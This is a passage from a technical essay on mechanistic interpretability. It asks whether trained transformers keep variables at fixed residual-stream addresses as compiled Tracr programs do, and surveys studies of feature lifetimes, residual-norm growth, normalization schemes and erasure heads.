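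This suggests another reason early layers might look empty. They could hold variables that have stable addresses but whose effects on the output depend heavily on context. For example, a variable that records whether a sentence is negated might raise a word's score in one context and lower it in another. Even if a compiler gave that variable its own dimension, the Jacobian lens might miss it.

### Variables that no token names

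All three lenses express their readings as tokens, so they work best for concepts with one-token names. The Jacobian lens shows photosynthesis only as the fragment "phot". It can find a concept that the model won't output in the current context, such as the 9 in the arithmetic example, but only if the concept tends to make the model output the corresponding token in other contexts.

Some variables affect the output without showing up in a lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top ten readings. When the researchers asked for the part of speech before showing the same passage, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model must have used the grammatical information in both cases, but the lens showed the word "adjective" only when the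 prompt asked for the part of speech.

The Jacobian lens also covers only a small part of the stream. About 25 of its token directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variance. Dictionary entries that don't align with these directions mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. A RASP program would track variables of this kind, so lens results are weak evidence about whether they keep the same direction from layer to layer.

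### A different address at each layer

A trained model could change its encoding at every layer in an orderly way, for example by rotating all variables together by 10 degrees per layer. A direction that reads a variable at one layer would then recover 98 percent of its value at the next layer but none of it nine layers later. The variables would not have fixed locations, as they do in a compiled program, but a researcher with one map per layer could still find every variable. The model could still use them too, because each layer has its own reading weights.

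Such a lookup table would work only if directions changed in the same way for every input. The Jacobian lens is some evidence that they do, since one matrix per layer gives useful readings on many different prompts. But the frac_prevs example shows that this matrix combines changes in a feature's direction with computation that later layers have yet to do.

Moving a variable also requires removing it from its old direction. To turn a value of 3 by 10 degrees from direction p towards an orthogonal direction q, a layer has to add 0.52 along q and subtract about 0.05 along p. After nine such turns, nothing remains along p. If the layers only added copies along new directions, the variable would still be readable along p. A lens fitted separately at each depth could give much the same readings whether the layers moved the variable or copied it.

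Some information stays in place for several layers, such as the duplicate-token signal in GPT-2 small. Lenses can't show how common this is, because researchers fit a new map at each layer. Finding out requires following individual features from the layer that writes them.

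## How long does an individual feature stay in the stream?

Researchers can follow individual features with sparse autoencoders, but each autoencoder's dictionary of features usually covers only one layer. Entry 500 in one dictionary has no connection with entry 500 in the next, so researchers need a rule for deciding when entries at two depths represent the same feature before they can measure how long it lasts.

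### Three ways to follow a feature

Suppose the word "panic" produces a value of 3 along direction p at one layer. At the next layer, the feature could still lie along p. It could have rotated, so that "panic" produces 3 along an orthogonal direction q and nothing along p. Or another feature could have replaced it, so that p now represents whether the text is a legal document.

One way to tell these cases apart is to train a dictionary for each layer and match entries in neighbouring layers by the cosine similarity of their directions. Another is to train one dictionary on vectors from every layer, which gives each entry the same direction throughout. A crosscoder is also a single dictionary, but each entry has one activation per token and a separate direction for each layer. An ideal version of each method would give these results:

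| Method | Feature stays along p | Feature rotates to q | Another feature takes over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching directions | match, cosine 1 | no match, cosine 0 | match, cosine 1 |
| One dictionary for all layers | one entry, active at both layers | two entries, each active at one layer | one entry, active on different words at each layer |
| Crosscoder | one entry with an unchanged direction | one entry whose direction changes | two entries, each with a direction at one layer |

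Matching and the shared dictionary identify a feature by its direction, while the crosscoder identifies it by its activity, so their results can differ even if every method works perfectly. Slow rotation is another complication, because a feature that turned 10 degrees per layer would match well at every step but be orthogonal to its original direction after nine layers.

### Matching neighbouring dictionaries

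Researchers can also match entries in separate dictionaries by their activations. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using 24,576 entries per layer and 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passing to the next layer if its activations correlated at 0.95 or above with those of an entry in that layer's dictionary. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80 percent in later layers.

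Some features lasted much longer. A feature for "panic" ran through six consecutive layers, and the correlation between each entry and the next never fell below 0.96. Others became narrower. An entry for "evidence" in any context at layer 2 led to one for evidence in court at layer 4.

The dictionaries probably cause some of the turnover. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same data share only some of their entries if they start from different random weights. To check whether the next dictionary had missed the vanished features, Balcells and colleagues looked for them in the part of the stream that it failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. But this check would not detect a feature that the next dictionary had divided among several entries, because the dictionary could still reconstruct that feature well.

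In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched directions instead, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in a layer's output, they found the closest entry in the previous layer's stream, in the current layer's attention output and in its MLP output. They then checked which of the three were active on the same token. If only the previous layer's entry was active, the feature had probably passed through unchanged. If only the attention or MLP entries were active, the current layer had probably created the feature. If the previous layer's entry was active along with at least one of the other two, this suggested that the current layer had modified an existing feature.

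Overall, the largest group of features had no active match. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some of these may be new combinations of old features, while others may reflect sporadic activations or matching errors. Unmatched features were especially common in layers 0 to 5. From about layer 16, more features came only from the previous layer, and after layer 18 fewer came only from the MLP. Attention was rarely the source in Gemma, possibly because the researchers' attention dictionaries were poorly trained. In Llama 3.1 8B, where they used existing dictionaries, attention was a much more common source.

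The matches were also causal. Removing a feature's closest match from the model's internal state switched the feature off much more often than removing one of the five closest matches at random. When several sources were active, switching the feature off usually required removing all of them.

The two studies seem to disagree about late layers, where Balcells' team found the most turnover and Laptev's found the most inheritance. However, they used different models and measured different things. For example, an entry for evidence in court could point in nearly the same direction as an earlier entry for all kinds of evidence, and both would be active in a passage about a trial. The pair would pass Laptev's test, but their activity could still fall short of the 0.95 correlation that Balcells' team required. Late layers may therefore refine existing features more often than they create new ones.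 Checking this would require applying both measures to the same model.

Following the best match from layer to layer can also make a feature seem to last longer than it does. One of Laptev's chains, which leads to a particle physics feature at layer 24, starts at layer 0 with an entry described as being about neglect or care in families, because every entry has some closest match. At layer 7, the feature has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP output about datasets and only 0.30 with its match in the previous layer. The best match among 16,384 random directions would be about 0.08, so the link to the previous layer is real but weak. After that, each layer's direction stays close to the previous one until layer 17, where the cosine is 0.79 with an MLP output about gauge theories and 0.48 with the previous layer. Plausibly, one feature lasted from layer 7 to layer 16, with different features before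 and after it.

### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single dictionary on all of a model's layers, which avoided the need to match entries between layers. They expected an entry to switch on at some layer and stay on, as a variable does in a compiled transformer. To test this, they measured the spread of each entry's activity across layers as the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation.

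This variance depends on whether it is computed over one token or many. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 10 on another. Its variance is 16 over both tokens together but 0 on each token alone.

Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the depth at which an entry was active averaged between 54 and 88 percent of the total variance for all entries together, so most entries were active over a wide range of depths. For a single token, an entry's variance in depth was only about 1 to 10 percent of its variance over many tokens.

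We can convert this into a rough lifetime. If activity is spread evenly over a 12-layer model, the total variance is 11.9. An entry with 70 percent of that has a variance of 8.3, and its variance for a single token is 1 to 10 percent of this, or 0.08 to 0.83. Equal activity at two neighbouring layers would give a variance of 0.25, and equal activity at three would give 0.67. An entry therefore typically stays active for one to three layers on a given token, although a few long-lasting entries could raise the average.

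It isn't clear why the active layer varies so much between tokens. The model may need more layers to recognize the same concept in some contexts than in others, or different features may use the same direction at different depths, as in the last column of the table. Either way, the entry doesn't stay active after it first appears the way a compiled variable does.

The spread over many tokens broadly increased with model size, as did the similarity between the stream's states at neighbouring layers. But the proportion of layers where an entry was active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens did not increase, and the single-token figure stayed at roughly 1 to 10 percent. There is therefore little evidence that a feature persists through a greater share of the layers in a larger model.

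The design of the dictionary may make features seem shorter-lived than they are. It rescales each vector and keeps only the 32 largest entries, so a feature that stays the same size can drop out once later layers add larger ones. Rotation could also make one feature look like several. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for rotation by applying a tuned lens to each layer before training the dictionary. On single tokens, entries then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall results were similar. They also found few entries with nearly the same direction, so the dictionary does not seem to store a slightly altered copy of each feature for every layer. This check would miss a feature that had rotated far enough for its directions to look unrelated.

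### Crosscoders and changing directions

A crosscoder handles large rotations by design. It computes its entries' activations f from the stream vectors aₗ at every layer l, then uses them to rebuild each of those vectors:

f = ReLU(Σ Eₗaₗ + b), âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

An entry's column in Dₗ is its direction at layer l, and the column's length shows how strongly the entry contributes there. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer, but the decline on either side was often gradual, and many features had columns of substantial length at most or all layers.

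Feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even where a feature remained strong. One feature kept a fairly steady direction for as long as it lasted, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the residual connections do not simply carry these features forward unchanged. A second crosscoder, trained on an MLP's input and output, supports this. Many features were present in both the input and the output, but often in rather different directions, so MLPs seem to pass some features on in a new direction.

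A feature's direction can drift like this while the feature stays in its old location. In the frac_prevs model, tokens:x and is_x always have the same value, so a crosscoder would represent them with one entry. Before the first MLP layer, that entry points along tokens:x. Afterwards it points halfway between tokens:x and is_x, a turn of 45 degrees. Both variables are still where the compiler put them, and a component that reads tokens:x still gets the right value. An MLP that copies a feature to another direction could have the same effect in a trained model.

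### When the dictionary merges or splits features

The number of layers an entry spans also depends on how training penalizes its size. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 at each of two layers. Lindsey and colleagues' penalty multiplies the activation by the sum of these lengths, so the total penalty is 2 whether the dictionary uses one shared entry or two separate ones. A shared entry still has an advantage because it leaves room in the dictionary for another feature.

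Lindsey and colleagues could instead have treated the two directions as one long vector of length √2. The penalty for the shared entry would then be 1.41, which would favor merging features from different layers whenever they occurred together, even if they had different meanings. The same arithmetic causes absorption within a single layer. Their experiments avoided this extra incentive, but a crosscoder still can't separate two features that are always active together.

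A crosscoder can also split a feature that changes gradually, because each entry has one activation shared by all layers. If a feature for "evidence" narrows to evidence in court at a later layer, the crosscoder needs one entry for legal uses at both layers and another for the remaining uses at the earlier layer.

*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the lengths of an entry's directions. The researchers trained crosscoders on eight layers from the middle of each of four models. For each entry, they divided the total length of its directions by the greatest length at any single layer, which gives 8 if the lengths are equal and 1 if all the length is at one layer. They then replaced each layer's input to the crosscoder with zeros, one layer at a time, and made the same calculation with the resulting changes in the entry's activation. In Pythia-410M,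 the average was above 7 for the lengths but only about 2 for the activation changes, so entries that seemed to span nearly all eight layers depended mainly on about two.

They then changed the crosscoder so that the layers shared some of the dictionary's parameters, and randomly hid 5 percent of the layer inputs during training to make it use information from elsewhere. Together these changes roughly doubled the input figure, but sharing parameters alone did not raise it.

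The input figure doesn't measure a feature's lifetime either. If the same information is present at eight layers, a crosscoder may read it from just one of them. The revised training rewards using more layers, so a higher figure partly reflects that reward. The 2026 results correct the earlier evidence from lengths, but they don't show that the typical feature lasts two or four layers.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. It measures how strongly each feature's direction would activate every feature in the following layer. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links made up 54.5 percent of the total, compared with 37.4 percent for a crosscoder and 23.1 percent for separate autoencoders. The new method had the most concentrated links in all eight models.

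This is partly circular, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge, because training rewards predictable links, but it shows that part of the apparent turnover depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Even with this training, not every feature persisted. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. But a feature for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, several attribution features merged, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

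### How many layers is typical?

When features are judged by meaning, they last several layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the entries in one layer of Gemma 2 2B one-to-one with those in another, choosing the pairs that minimized the total difference between their weights. A language model then judged whether descriptions of the paired entries meant the same thing. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers, roughly a fifth of the network.

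In the first ten layers, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, which averaged 141 active entries at layer 2 but 59 at layer 3. Using dictionaries with similar numbers of active entries improved the matches. Descriptions are also an unreliable way to tell whether two entries represent the same feature. In Balcells' "panic" chain, neighbouring entries had almost identical activity, yet their descriptions ranged from the word itself to "a sense of urgency or crisis".

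Features may have no typical lifetime. Lindsey and colleagues also trained crosscoders whose entries could each cover only a limited window of neighbouring layers. Performance improved fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, which suggests a broad mixture of short-lived and long-lived features. If most features lasted for about five layers, widening the window beyond five should have brought little further improvement.

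Features for broad concepts are the best candidates for long lifetimes. In Gemma 2 2B, the revised crosscoder's entries for US states and cities, negative emotions and verbs of advocacy drew on about seven of the eight layers, while entries for digits and closing brackets drew on only one. But a token's identity may remain readable at many depths, and a crosscoder can detect it from just one of them, so digits could last just as long. These results also measure activity, so they don't establish that the broad concepts keep the same direction across layers.

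The best-supported estimate is therefore that many features stay in a fixed location for a few layers, and a minority stay much longer. This is still very different from a compiled variable, which keeps its address from the layer that writes it until the output. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because a feature can disappear from a dictionary while its value remains in the stream, unchanged but small compared with what later layers have added.

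## Why does the norm of the residual stream grow with depth?

The norm of the residual stream (the length of its vector) usually grows from layer to layer, which can make values stored early hard to read in later layers. Whether this matters for a program-like layout depends on how fast the norm grows and on what else the stream contains along the value's direction.

### The arithmetic of adding vectors

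When a layer adds an update u to the stream h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

Suppose the stream h has length 10 and the update u has length 3. If they are at right angles, h·u is 0 and the new length is √109, or about 10.4. If they point the same way, the new length is 13, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 7. The update shortens the stream only if the cosine between them is below −‖u‖/(2‖h‖), which is −0.15 here. An update can therefore point slightly against the stream and still lengthen it.

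Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so adding an unrelated update to the residual stream normally increases its norm. How fast the norm grows depends on the size of the updates. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) work through a simple case in which the stream starts with norm 1 and each layer adds an update of norm 1 orthogonal to the stream. After l layers the norm is √(1 + l), which is about 3.6 after 12 layers and 7 after 48. If every update pointed in the same direction as the stream, the norms would be 13 and 49.

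Exponential growth requires updates that get larger as the stream does. For example, if every layer adds an update that is orthogonal to the stream and 30 percent as long, the stream's length grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.044, per layer.

### Why normalization allows growth

The absolute length of the residual stream has no effect on the output if the model normalizes the stream before each layer and before the unembedding. Normalization gives the same vector for h and 10h, so multiplying the embeddings and every update by ten would leave all the attention weights and logits the same.

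An update of a given size changes the stream's direction less when the stream is longer. An orthogonal update of length 3 turns a stream of length 10 by about 17 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by less than 2 degrees. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, estimate how large a layer's output must be to overwrite everything before it. If L earlier layers each contributed an independent vector of length 1, their sum would be about √L long, so the next layer's output would need to be about that long too.

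Normalization also removes the stream's length from the layer's input. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a layer can adjust its output to the typical length at its depth but not to the length at a particular token. The same output may change the direction of one token's stream considerably and barely affect another's.

### Measured growth and where it comes from

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41. The norm also grows roughly exponentially over long stretches of layers in models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. But in GPT-2 small it grows faster than exponentially, and in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models it shrinks in some layers.

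In GPT-2 XL, much of this growth comes from the weights. The norms of the heads' output-value matrices rise with depth at about the same rate as the norms of the attention outputs. The MLP weight matrices show no such pattern individually, but if we give every MLP random inputs of the same norm, the norms of their outputs grow with depth at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. The share of neurons that activate also rises with depth, mainly in the first half of the model.

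These figures count the learned gains in the normalization step as part of the weights, and the gains may cause much of the growth. Franke and colleagues suspect this because developers often exempt the gains from weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 language models and found that the gains before the MLP blocks generally grow with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gains for about 99 percent of the dimensions follow nearly the same upward path.

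Training may produce this growth because writing new values at a larger size, which makes old ones relatively small, is easier than erasing the old ones. To erase a value of 3, a layer has to write exactly −3 along the same direction. But after normalization, that value is twice as large in a stream of length 30 as in one of length 60, so the layer's input doesn't determine how much to subtract. Writing larger new values doesn't require this precision. The behaviour of the first token fits this explanation. Its stream is the same in every text and therefore predictable, and its length doesn't follow the exponential curve. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the first token is unusual in other ways.

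Srivastava and Kanan instead interpret the gains as a code for the layer's position in the network. Their measurements show that the gains vary regularly with depth, but not that any component uses them to identify its layer. Each layer already has its own weights, so it isn't obvious why it would need such a code.

### How much an early value fades

If no later layer changes a value, we can use these growth rates to calculate how much of its original share of the stream's length it keeps. The second column uses the rate for GPT-2 XL, and the third uses Figliolia and Millidge's simple case, for a value present from the start.

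| Layers later | Growth of 4.5% per layer | Equal orthogonal updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 41% |
| 12 | 59% | 28% |
| 48 | 12% | 14% |

The 12 percent figure is an extrapolation, since the norm in GPT-2 XL grows at this rate for only about 36 layers. At this growth rate, a value's share halves in about 16 layers. That is too slow to explain why many dictionary entries in the previous section were active for only one to three layers, unless they were already close to the threshold for being counted.

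Fading is a much smaller problem for a value with its own orthogonal direction. Forty-eight layers later, the model could recover the value by reading it with weights about eight times as large, though not exactly, because the stream's norm varies between tokens. If other information overlaps with that direction, the larger weights also amplify the interference.

Suppose a value starts out as 10 percent of the stream's length in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions. If the rest of the stream points in a random direction, its component along the value's direction interferes with the value, and is typically 1/√1,600, or 2.5 percent, of the stream's length. As the stream grows, the value falls to 5.9 percent of the total after 12 layers, which is still more than twice the typical interference, and to 1.2 percent after 48 layers, which is about half of it. Growth therefore makes overlap more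 harmful to values that a model has to keep for many layers.

### How Llama 3.1 uses its layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) made the most detailed study of how much each layer contributes, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and used ten maths word problems for most measurements. The norm of the residual stream grew rapidly with depth, while the norms of the attention and MLP outputs grew more slowly.

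Csordás and colleagues divided the norm of each layer's update by the norm of the stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, then dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. They suggest that weight decay makes it harder for later layers' updates to grow in proportion to the stream.

They also measured the cosine between each update and the stream, which was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was negative for most of the rest of the first half, so the updates there tended to oppose the stream. It abruptly became positive near the middle, at about the same depth where the relative size of the updates dropped.

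The stream can grow even when an update has a negative cosine with it. If an update is 30 percent as long as the stream and the cosine is −0.1, the stream grows by 1.5 percent. An update 10 percent as long as the stream, with a cosine of 0.2, makes it grow by 2.5 percent. Smaller updates in the second half could therefore still produce substantial growth if they had positive cosines with the stream.

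Csordás and colleagues interpret negative cosines as erasing features and positive ones as strengthening them. A single cosine for a whole update measures this only crudely, because a layer can remove one feature while writing several new ones, and the cosine doesn't show the new ones. Interference between features also makes it less reliable.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed these updates considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for the model's output probabilities. So these layers mostly contribute to the output in ways that later layers don't build on.

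In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the final prediction at about the middle layer. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token. These later layers seem to write mostly along directions that the output layer reads and other layers largely ignore.

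They found no sign that the models use more layers for harder problems. On competition maths problems and on questions that require several facts, the depth of the influential layers didn't depend on the difficulty or the number of steps. But small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps, so the finding doesn't hold for all transformers.

The broad pattern also appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, all layers made substantial contributions, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. Until about layer 40, its layers seemed to add information without building much on each other's results from earlier tokens, and then the model began to combine those results.

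This suggests that some early values stay usable for dozens of layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this more directly in the Llama models by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and leaving everything else unchanged. Only some pairs of layers had strong direct connections, but those pairs weren't always close together. Evidently, some layers can still read from distant earlier layers despite the growth in the norm.

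### Does growth make late layers weak?

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of late layers to the growth of the norm. The researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models without retraining. Removing a layer after about the 18th generally made little difference to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In BERT-Large, which normalizes the stream after each addition, late layers mattered more than early ones. The same contrast appeared between two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized.

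*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Among models of equal width, those with more layers had higher variance after the last layer, and their individual layers were less effective.

These results are consistent with the finding that Llama's late layers matter for output probabilities. A multiple-choice score changes only if the model's top-ranked answer changes, and many late layers may be adjusting the probabilities of other tokens.

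Sun and colleagues use derivatives to explain the weakness. Normalization divides by the stream's size, so as the stream grows, a change in it has less effect on the normalized vector. What a late layer adds to the stream then hardly depends on small changes in its input, and the layer as a whole behaves almost like one that copies the stream unchanged.

This argument holds only if the updates grow more slowly than the stream. If the stream is ten times longer and the layer also writes ten times as much, the layer's relative effect is the same. Under steady exponential growth, the updates grow in proportion to the stream, so early values weaken but late layers do not. If the updates are instead orthogonal and equal in length, late layers do become weak, because the update at layer l is only 1/√l as long as the stream. Llama 3.1 70B seems to be closer to exponential growth in its first half,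 while its updates grow more slowly than the stream in the second.

### Changing the normalization

Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalizes only the input to each block. Researchers have tried several alternatives. In the table, F is an attention or MLP block, N is normalization and l is the layer number.

| Design | Update to the stream | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | h + F(N(h)) | often close to exponential after training |
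| LayerNorm Scaling | h + F(N(h)/√l) | slower |
| Peri-LN | h + N(F(N(h))) | slower, with roughly linear variance |
| Post-LN | N(h + F(h)) | almost none |

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling. In a model with 130 million parameters, it cut the variance after the last layer from about 175 to 25, which corresponds to a residual stream norm about 2.6 times smaller. Removing late layers from this model also did more damage with the scaling than without it. In a model with a billion parameters, the scaling lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7.

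Kapl, Angelis and colleagues did not find this benefit in the longer training runs of *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, compared with 8.9 billion for Sun's billion-parameter model. LayerNorm Scaling gave almost the same loss as the standard design, and the predictions settled even earlier in the network.

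Starting with a shallow model and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers during training did help. On a variable-assignment task, the standard model had nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, but the models with inserted layers kept improving until the last layer. Weak late layers are therefore partly a result of how a model is trained, and slowing the growth of the stream's norm doesn't reliably fix them.

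Peri-LN normalizes each block's output as well as its input, so each block adds a roughly constant amount of variance. Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 use versions of it. In *Peri-LN* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues found that it kept growth much lower than Pre-LN did and reduced the loss at all three model sizes tested, up to 3.2 billion parameters. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the variance in such a model can grow at most with the square of depth, whereas Pre-LN has no comparable limit. But the learned gains on the block outputs still let later layers add more to the stream. When Kim and colleagues fixed these gains at 1, the deeper layers changed the stream less.

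Figliolia and Millidge go further by storing the stream's direction and length separately. Their design removes the part of each update that lies along the stream and scales the rest relative to the stream's current length, so a layer can only turn the stream. In one comparison, this made the norm about 120 times smaller. Total turning kept rising almost linearly as they added layers, but began to level off in standard models. Their design also had a lower loss at all five depths they tried, from 18 to 40 layers.

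A large residual-stream norm is evidently not harmful in itself, since Srivastava and Kanan got good results with a method that increases it. Their method scales down each layer's input and scales up its output, according to a learned schedule. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times as high as without the method, so its norm was 2 to 10 times as large. The loss was still lower than with Pre-LN, Peri-LN or LayerNorm Scaling. In a separate test with narrow models, the loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, while Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

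Keeping the stream's norm small doesn't preserve its contents either. Suppose a Post-LN layer adds an orthogonal update that is 30 percent as long as the stream, then restores the original length. Everything stored earlier shrinks by a factor of 1.044, the same factor by which its share of the stream would have fallen if the norm had grown. A layer that substantially changes the stream's direction has to reduce the share of what was there before, whether or not the norm grows. Post-LN also makes deep models harder to train because gradients have to pass back through the normalization at every layer, as *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) explains.

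### Growth during training and misleading averages

The norm can grow during training without growing faster with depth. If the norms at three depths are 10, 20 and 40 early in training and 100, 200 and 400 later, the stream has grown tenfold, but values written by early layers fade no faster with depth than before. They fade faster only if the ratios between depths increase.

In practice, those ratios often change. Kim and colleagues found that the variance in a Pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters rose roughly linearly with depth before training, and exponentially after training on a few billion tokens. Franke and colleagues also found that the deeper layers of a smaller model ended up with longer input vectors. Training therefore produces the steep profile, which is not just a consequence of adding many vectors.

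Averages over tokens can exaggerate growth because of massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions. If 99 tokens have a residual stream norm of 50 and the first token has a norm of 5,000, the mean is 99.5, nearly twice the typical value. The root mean square is about 502, while the median is still 50. This is why the growth rate for GPT-2 XL leaves out the first position. At that position, the huge value does make everything else fade after normalization.

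### Growth in a compiled model

The stream in a Tracr model also grows, but stored values don't shrink, because the model doesn't divide the stream by its length. At the last x in the frac_prevs example, the stream has length 1.73 after the embedding, 2 after the model computes is_x, and 2.06 after it computes frac_prevs. Each update goes into an empty block, so its cosine with the stream is exactly zero, and a later layer still reads the token's value as 1. With normalization before each layer, that value would have shrunk by 16 percent by the end. Sah's compiled circuits avoid this problem by storing a reference value that shrinks in the same proportion.

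The negative cosines in Llama are compatible with a program-like layout. When a PSL program overwrites a variable by subtracting its old code and adding a new one of the same length, the update points partly against the stream but leaves the stream's length unchanged. The second half of Llama is harder to reconcile with a compiled program. Its updates tend to reinforce what the stream already contains, but writing the same value again would serve no purpose in a compiled program.

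## Do trained models erase stored information to reuse the space?

Tracr keeps a variable's block reserved until the output, even after every component that needs the variable has read it. An ordinary compiler works out when a program last uses each variable, then reuses its storage for another variable. A transformer could do this too, but its layers can only add to the residual stream, so it would have to cancel the old value.

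The frac_prevs program could write frac_prevs to the dimension that holds is_x, because no component needs is_x after the second attention layer has read it. One head would add the new fraction, as before. Another head in the same layer would attend only to the current position and add the negative of is_x. At the final x, the dimension holds 1, the two heads add 1/2 and −1, and the result is 1/2, the correct fraction. The stream would then need 13 dimensions instead of 14. Hand-built transformers already do something similar, for example with PSL's registers. The constructions in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also delete stored numbers so that they don't interfere when the same layers run again.

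### The memory-management conjecture

Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some neurons and heads in trained models perform "memory management" because the stream is so crowded. These components would clear space by reading what earlier components wrote and writing its negative.

They saw two hints of this in the weights. Some neurons' output directions are nearly opposite to their input directions. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have output-value matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they write certain directions back with the sign reversed, as the second head in the example above does.

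Such weights don't guarantee that a component clears a direction every time. Suppose a neuron reads direction p, applies a ReLU and writes along −p. It cancels a value of 3 but leaves a value of −3 untouched, because the ReLU turns negative inputs into 0. Elhage and colleagues also warned that these components might delete information only in some contexts.

Many newer models use gated neurons, which read two directions and can therefore make deletion conditional. Ignoring normalization, a neuron with input direction p, gate direction g and output direction −p adds

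−Swish(h·g) (h·p) p

where Swish is another name for SiLU. If Swish(h·g) is 1, the neuron clears p completely, whether the stored value is positive or negative. If it is 0, the neuron does nothing.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the cosine between each neuron's input and output directions in 12 models with gated neurons. In every model, the median was positive in the early-middle layers and negative near the end. Neurons therefore tend to strengthen what they detect, or add something related to it, until the last few layers. Neurons in those layers tend to remove what they detect, but little computation remains that could use any freed space. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these late neurons sharpen the prediction by removing information irrelevant to the next token. In GPT-2, which has no gates,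 earlier research found neurons that oppose what they detect mostly in the early layers. That would fit memory management better, since later layers could use the freed space.

Opposing weights can even strengthen a value. A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has opposing weights for the word "again" but reinforces that word when it is weakly present, because Swish is slightly negative for small negative inputs.

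### A head whose output disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tested the conjecture on GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. Their revised version of 2024 defines erasure in three steps:

1. A component writes its output to the stream.
2. Later components read this output and use it.
3. An erasing component reads the output and writes its negative.

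To track an output b, they used the projection ratio

a·b / ‖b‖²

which measures how much of b is present in another vector a. Suppose a head writes b = (3, 4) and the stream is then a = (−5, 10). Both a·b and ‖b‖² are 25, so the ratio is 1 and the whole output is present. If a later head writes (−2.4, −3.2), its own ratio with b is −0.8, and the stream's ratio falls to 0.2.

Janiak and colleagues calculated these ratios for every head and MLP on 300 samples of the model's training data. The most striking case was a head in layer 0, the first layer. The table gives the median share of that head's output present in the stream, both in normal runs and in runs where the researchers hid the output from the heads that erase it.

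| Point in the network | Normal run | Output hidden from erasing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| After attention in layer 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| End of layer 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| After attention in layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

In normal runs, six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently subtracted from the earlier head's output. Their combined ratio had a median of −0.91, so they typically removed about 91 percent of it. In at least a quarter of cases the ratio was below −1.1, meaning they subtracted more than the earlier head had written.

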